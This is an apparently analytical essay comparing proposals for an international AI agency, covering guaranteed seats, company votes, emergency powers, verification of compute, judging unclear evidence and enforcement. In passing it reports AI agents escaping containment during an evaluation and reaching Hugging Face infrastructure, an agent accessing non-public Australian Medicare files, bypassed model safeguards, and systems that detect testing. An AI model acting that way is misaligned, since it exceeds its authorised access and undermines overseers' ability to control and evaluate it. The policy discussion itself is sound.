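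Another objection is that the halt might not last. One critic reported that similar agreements often broke down in war games. This is weak evidence, because the results depend on the players and the scenario. But the concern is reasonable, because the treaty might need to survive for decades and its November version depends on two rival governments continuing to cooperate. If either left, the Council would have one member, and no other state could vote to rebuild it.

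Critics have also complained that the agreement lacks an exit plan. The November paper suggests some conditions for lifting the restrictions, including strong controls on misuse and a record of several years of solving safety problems. It does not appoint anyone to judge whether they have been met, so the decision would fall to whoever can change the rules.

Under the November draft, the United States and China could end the halt together, even if every other member thought it was too early. Under the September draft, the Director-General and a majority of the Council could raise the training limits, but every member state would have to accept an amendment to remove the ban on superintelligence. One small country could therefore keep the ban in force after the rest of the world had decided it was safe to proceed, though the larger powers could then withdraw. A better rule for ending such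 restrictions would require approval from both the Council and a large majority of all members, after independent scientists had published their assessment of the risks.

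## Where designs for an AI agency disagree

In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland asked UN member states to consider creating an international institution for advanced AI. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews. Their call does not specify who would sit on its board, how members would vote or who would run it. Researchers who have worked out such details disagree about which members deserve a guaranteed seat, whether companies should vote, how much the head may do alone, who judges unclear evidence and who enforces the decision.

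### Proposals with organs and proposals without them

Christoph (2024) sets out one of the most detailed designs in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, a paper for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. IAIGO would ban unauthorised development of AGI, coordinate an international research programme and share out the benefits. It would have an assembly, an executive council, a board of scientists and a commission on ethics.

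Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose a slower start in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. States would first sign a short treaty that sets out shared aims and creates an assembly called the Conference of the Parties. A later protocol on safety could add a council, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, a joint laboratory and an adjudicator.

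Leaving the protocol until after the treaty makes the treaty easier to sign, because governments can join before they agree on who gets power. But they would have the same arguments when they negotiated the protocol, and a state could sign the treaty and then stay out of the protocol. CIGI would accept a small core group at first, though the protocol is eventually supposed to apply to everyone.

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and other lighter measures rather than an agency. The UN has since created the panel and the dialogue. The advisory body accepted that states might need an institution with powers to verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

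The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a Norwegian and Finnish text, asks UN members to explore creating a body that would write common standards, make it possible to verify compliance, and call governments together once AI models pass certain thresholds of capability. The text does not set those thresholds or create any organs, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

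| Question | IAIGO | CIGI's safety protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed seats | Leading AI nations and company leaders, alongside rotating members | Left open |
| Companies | Vote in the assembly and sit on the council | No vote |
| Emergencies | Council chair and two deputies act, then the full council reviews | Left open |
| Unclear evidence | Arbitrators, then a tribunal of nine judges | Scientists assess the risk, and the most cautious reasonable estimate guides the rules |
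| Enforcement | Loss of computing power, with support from the UN Security Council | The council decides on sanctions |

### Who gets a guaranteed seat

Christoph would give seats to the leading AI nations because they are unlikely to join a body that ignores their strategic interests, as MIRI also argues. Without those nations, the agency would also lack many of the people who could understand an inspection report.

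However, a rule allocating seats by computing power would be difficult to write. If an American company rents a data centre in the Gulf, either country could claim the chips. A rule based on leading developers has the same problem, since Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London but belongs to an American company. Giving seats to the states with the most chips would also reward the build-up that the agency might need to slow down. The rule could count only chips that a state has declared and opened to inspection, which would at least give governments a reason to declare them.

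MIRI's September draft guarantees seats to the five permanent members of the Security Council. This avoids having to rank countries, and it involves the states that can veto sanctions in the finding of non-compliance that leads to them. But all five already sit on the IAEA's board, and Russia and China still obstructed the Iran case at the Security Council. The rule also leaves out several countries that are essential to making AI chips.

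The case for equal regional seats rests on who bears the risk. CIGI argues that a globally representative process should make decisions about dangers to all of humanity, and that a small group in rich countries now makes them. Suppose a board had twenty members, four from each of five regions, and needed fourteen votes for a decision. Blocking one would take seven members, so the United States and China together would need five allies. Many governments would see this limit as the purpose of the arrangement, but the two countries would probably see it as a reason to stay out.

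Weighted votes could make the seats matter less. In IAIGO's assembly, each state with advanced AI would get 100 basic votes, each state in a middle tier 50 and each of the rest 25. Companies and civil society groups would share 200. If 193 states joined, with ten in the top tier and forty in the middle, the top tier would hold less than 15 per cent of the 6,775 votes and the bottom tier more than half.

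Christoph gives top-tier states extra votes for technological contributions and middle-tier states extra votes for population, but his description of the assembly gives no formula for either. If the middle tier's extra votes are ignored, the ten leading states would need about 1,900 more votes between them to block a decision that required a two-thirds majority. The missing formula would therefore determine who controlled the assembly.

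Another IAIGO rule prevents any member or coalition from using more than 40 per cent of the votes. Taken literally, this would stop the assembly from deciding anything, because any majority is a coalition with more than 40 per cent. Christoph presumably means formal blocs, in which case governments could get round the limit by coordinating informally.

### Whether companies should vote

In the example above, the 200 votes for companies and civil society would be only 3 per cent of the total. Because that number is fixed, their share would be larger in a smaller organisation. With thirty members, five of them in the top tier and ten in the middle, it would be almost 13 per cent. Company leaders would also sit on IAIGO's executive council.

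The argument for including companies is that they have most of what the agency needs, so a body made up only of states might adopt rules it could not apply. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, notes that a few companies control much of the computing power, money and expertise, as well as access to the most advanced systems. Secretary-General Guterres said at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

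Companies have already signed one international text on AI safety alongside governments. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call with four civil society organisations and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026).

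According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the developers promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities and risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build in ways to interrupt them. In return, governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, and none of these promises required giving companies a vote.

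There is a precedent for giving industry a vote. At the International Labour Organization's annual conference, each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and all four vote separately. But the employers are balanced by an equal number of workers, and they usually vote on rules for whole industries. Advanced AI has so few developers that many decisions would name a single company, and OpenAI, for example, would be voting on itself or its closest competitor.

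Christoph would appoint researchers from companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind to IAIGO's scientific board, which would approve or reject research proposals. A company's employee could therefore help to refuse a rival's project. CIGI's proposal limits the scientific commission to assessing risks and advising the council. This gives the scientists less influence but makes governments answerable for the decision.

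Some critics would give companies a smaller role. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that politicians are losing control of the companies, not of the technology, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. An agency could get technical knowledge from companies without giving them a role in its decisions. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that leading developers have begun giving independent evaluators the same access to models that the developers' own staff have. If that practice spreads, there will be less reason to give companies votes.

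### How much the head may decide alone

A board that discussed incidents only at quarterly meetings would get to them six weeks after they happened, on average. AI systems can do a lot in that time. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No customer had used the system yet, so governments that waited for a product launch before acting would have been too late.

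This is the main reason for letting the head act first and ask the board later, which both MIRI drafts would allow for training limits. Christoph gives such powers to the council instead. Its chair and at least two deputies could order a dangerous system shut down or restrict access to computing power worldwide, and the full council would review the order within 48 hours.

Three people are less likely than one to act on a mistake or a grudge, but they would come from the council, where governments and companies have their own interests. IAIGO's leadership posts are supposed to alternate between regions and types of member, so a company executive could at times help decide whether to shut down a competitor's model. A head who works for the organisation has, in principle, no such conflict.

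IAIGO's emergency rules also contradict each other. A separate passage lets two-thirds of the "available" council members approve measures and gives the full council seven days to review them. If only six members were available, four could restrict computing power around the world. Such an order would have little effect if its targets could plausibly argue that the council had used the wrong procedure.

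Opponents of strong emergency powers can point to June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that somebody had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence and how anyone could review it.

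The case also weakens the argument against an international head, because without one, a single government acted alone and without careful debate, and users everywhere lost access. An order from an international head could at least come with published reasons and an expiry date. A harder objection to meet is that a government answers to its own courts and voters, while the head of an agency may answer only to a board that meets a few times a year.

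The Norwegian and Finnish call would require much less of the agency's head. If crossing a threshold triggers a meeting of states, someone only has to establish that a model has crossed it. Governments would accept the power to make that finding more readily than a power to shut systems down, but a meeting would not stop an agent already inside someone else's network.

### Whether software can be counted like uranium

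Several supporters of an agency cite the history of nuclear inspection. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have managed before. Ahmet Üzümcü headed the OPCW until 2018, so he has more experience with inspectorates than most people in this debate.

Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely. He told Lenta.ru that verifying a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible because advanced projects may be secret, the technology has both civilian and military uses, and it spreads quickly to huge numbers of users and many other systems.

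Nuclear inspectors work partly as accountants. They take the amount of material a site started with, add deliveries, subtract shipments and compare the result with what they measure, so stolen uranium appears as a shortfall. This method would not detect the theft of an AI model, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. Finding every listed file does not show an inspector whether another copy exists.

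Capability is even harder to measure. Christoph offers 1,000 petaflop-days of computing (about 8.6 × 10²² operations) as one of the thresholds that distinguish AGI from narrower systems. GPT-4, which came out the year before his proposal, used more than a hundred times as much, and few people would call it AGI. A treaty with that threshold would have misclassified products already on sale.

Supporters can reply that chips are physical objects, that few companies make the best ones and that large data centres are hard to hide. The nuclear comparison works reasonably well for chips and data centres. It also holds if tracking is somewhat imprecise, since the IAEA has never had a perfect inventory of the world's nuclear material and still found Iran's undeclared work.

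But counting chips would have revealed little about the July incident. Biometric Update notes that the risk from an autonomous system depends on its passwords, tools and network access as well as on the model. An agency could know exactly how many chips OpenAI had and still miss a badly configured test. Chip counting is therefore better suited to enforcing a limit on training than to preventing accidents with existing models.

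Regroup Playbook prefers aviation to nuclear technology as a model, because governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, while AI, like flying, is already part of daily life. The comparison is a good argument for common safety rules and incident reports. It is less helpful for dealing with a government that wants to conceal an AI project, since airlines have good reason to let other countries see their aircraft.

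### Who judges unclear evidence

If inspectors cannot simply count what they are looking for, many of their findings will be ambiguous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside AI chips, and two rely on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Much of the equipment has not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

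Several layers make cheating harder, because a state that defeats one still has to defeat the others. Several independent alarms are also much harder to explain away than a single alarm, which might come from a broken sensor or an angry employee.

The number of alarms the agency requires makes a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that it monitors 1,000 sites, ten of which are cheating. Suppose also that each of the six layers independently catches a cheating site half the time and wrongly reports an honest site 5 per cent of the time.

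| Alarms needed to flag a site | Cheating sites flagged, out of 10 | Honest sites flagged, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| One | About 10 | 262 |
| Two | About 9 | 32 |
| Three | About 7 | 2 |

If the agency acted on a single alarm, it would catch nearly all the cheats but accuse 262 honest sites. If it waited for three, most of the flagged sites would be guilty, but about three cheats would escape. Real layers would not be fully independent. For example, a government that hid an entire data centre would evade all the monitoring devices at once.

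Choosing a row in that table means deciding which mistake is worse, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. They are better placed to judge whether a particular alarm is genuine. It would be sensible for states to set the standard before any case arises and for someone else to apply it. States could also set a low standard for an inspection and a higher one for a finding of non-compliance.

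Inspectors have the advantage of seeing the site. But they also need the government's cooperation for their next visit, as WHO did in China, which may make them reluctant to accuse it. Many are also likely to have worked for one of the few leading developers.

A government might prefer to be judged by an independent panel, which would have less at stake than its rivals. Under IAIGO, a dispute would go to mediation, then to arbitrators who must finish within 60 days, and finally to a tribunal of nine judges. The tribunal needs a two-thirds majority, so four judges could block a ruling. But states may refuse to show the judges intelligence, who would then have to rule without it.

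States would bear the consequences of a compliance finding, and they often hold the best records. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal. An Australian government review later found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data. Australia was well placed to check its own system, but if a treaty had made the severity of the breach depend on whether the agent reached such data, the government would have both supplied the evidence and decided how severe the breach was.

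Under CIGI's rule for unsettled science, experts would produce a reasonable range of risk estimates, and regulators would be guided by the most cautious ones. Suppose the estimates for a new model ran from a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand, and the council had set the limit at one in ten thousand. The agency would treat the model as too dangerous, and its developer would have a strong reason to produce better evidence.

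The rule gives considerable power to whoever decides which estimates are reasonable. One pessimistic expert could stop a project, so a government that wanted to delay a rival would have good reason to nominate such experts. Using the average instead would hide the possibility that the pessimist is right. A panel could publish the full range of estimates and explain any exclusions, so that the council could not present its decision as purely scientific.

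IAIGO's certification test is precise but still leaves room for argument. IAIGO would certify a system only if it kept to its ethical limits in more than 99.99 per cent of 10,000 test scenarios. A single failure gives exactly 99.99 per cent, so the system would need a perfect score. Yet at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a perfect score over 10,000 independent tests is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, three times the rate the standard is meant to rule out. The result would be even less reliable if the system could detect that it was being tested.

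Komaitis doubts that a single overseer should make such judgements. He recommends a network of institutions, like those that run the internet, where one body develops technical standards and regional registries coordinate network addresses. Several centres of expertise would be harder to capture, and they could check one another's work. The weak point is that network operators follow internet standards because they want to connect to everyone else, and a developer with a secret model would not have that reason to comply.

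### Who enforces a finding

IAIGO would call on the Security Council to act against states under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows binding sanctions and the use of force. The advantage is that the Council can bind every UN member, including countries that never joined the AI treaty. But although Christoph removes the veto from IAIGO's own council, the United States and China could still protect themselves by vetoing enforcement in the Security Council.

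An agency could enforce its rules without the Security Council if it controlled something that states or companies need. IAIGO would cut violators off from computing power and restrict their trade in AI hardware. It would lift the most serious sanctions only after 24 months of full compliance and closer monitoring. These sanctions could work against a company, or against a country that imports its chips. They would work against the United States only if the Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese suppliers all kept applying them under heavy American pressure.

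Another possibility is to set conditions on companies' access to markets. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued in November 2026 that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in a market, dpa-AFX reports. This is simpler than certifying whole countries, because a government can apply it to one company at a time. Like certification, though, it does little to restrain a government that develops AI for its own use.

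The Paris Call has no such penalty yet. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The signatories promised only to study a mechanism for international cooperation.

Spielkamp would start with existing laws. He argues that negotiating a global agreement will take years, during which companies can carry on as before. The European Union and the United States could already enforce European rules and laws against computer hacking. He thinks the prospect of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end reckless behaviour.

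He is probably right that this would be quicker. National law already has courts, police and budgets, which a new agency would lack. But it depends on the government with jurisdiction being willing to act, and it does little about a project run by that government. It also doesn't assure China that American regulators are being strict with American companies. The two approaches are compatible, and CIGI's design relies heavily on national licensing under common standards.

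### What governments have asked for

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The United States then voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel in 2026.

The US position has since shifted slightly. The US Treasury Secretary attended the Paris meeting in November 2026, although the United States was not among the first signatories. At home, President Trump had gathered technology leaders in September to adopt a voluntary code of conduct, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. Sending a cabinet member to Paris suggests that the US government has not ruled out all cooperation, but not that it is close to accepting inspectors.

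China has been more supportive of international institutions. According to CIGI, China had expressed support by 2024 for a UN-led process to create one, and it has since founded WAICO. No permanent member of the Security Council, including China, was among the first signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call.

| Government | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Norway and Finland | Explore a new institution for standards and verification |
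| Türkiye | A UN convention |
| Singapore | A framework convention, with mandatory testing and incident reports |
| Germany | Mandatory testing and incident reports |
| United Kingdom | Global principles, with AI high on the agenda of its G20 presidency in 2027 |
| France | The Paris Call, linked to market access |
| Japan | More cooperation on evaluating risks, with room for different national approaches |

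The first signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call represented twenty states and the European Commission, and by October more than thirty countries had signed, according to Komaitis. The signatories include Kazakhstan and South Africa, which had also signed WAICO's founding agreement, so some governments evidently see no need to choose between a Chinese-led body and a UN one.

On 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). But he told reporters at the end of the summit that the call from Barbados was for states to begin discussions. His successor would have to hold governments to the one-year deadline.

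The General Assembly was due to discuss responsible AI at an informal meeting on 15 December, ahead of the Global Dialogue in May 2027. Neither meeting can create an agency, but they could show whether the governments that want one are ready to discuss its votes and seats, which most of them have so far avoided.
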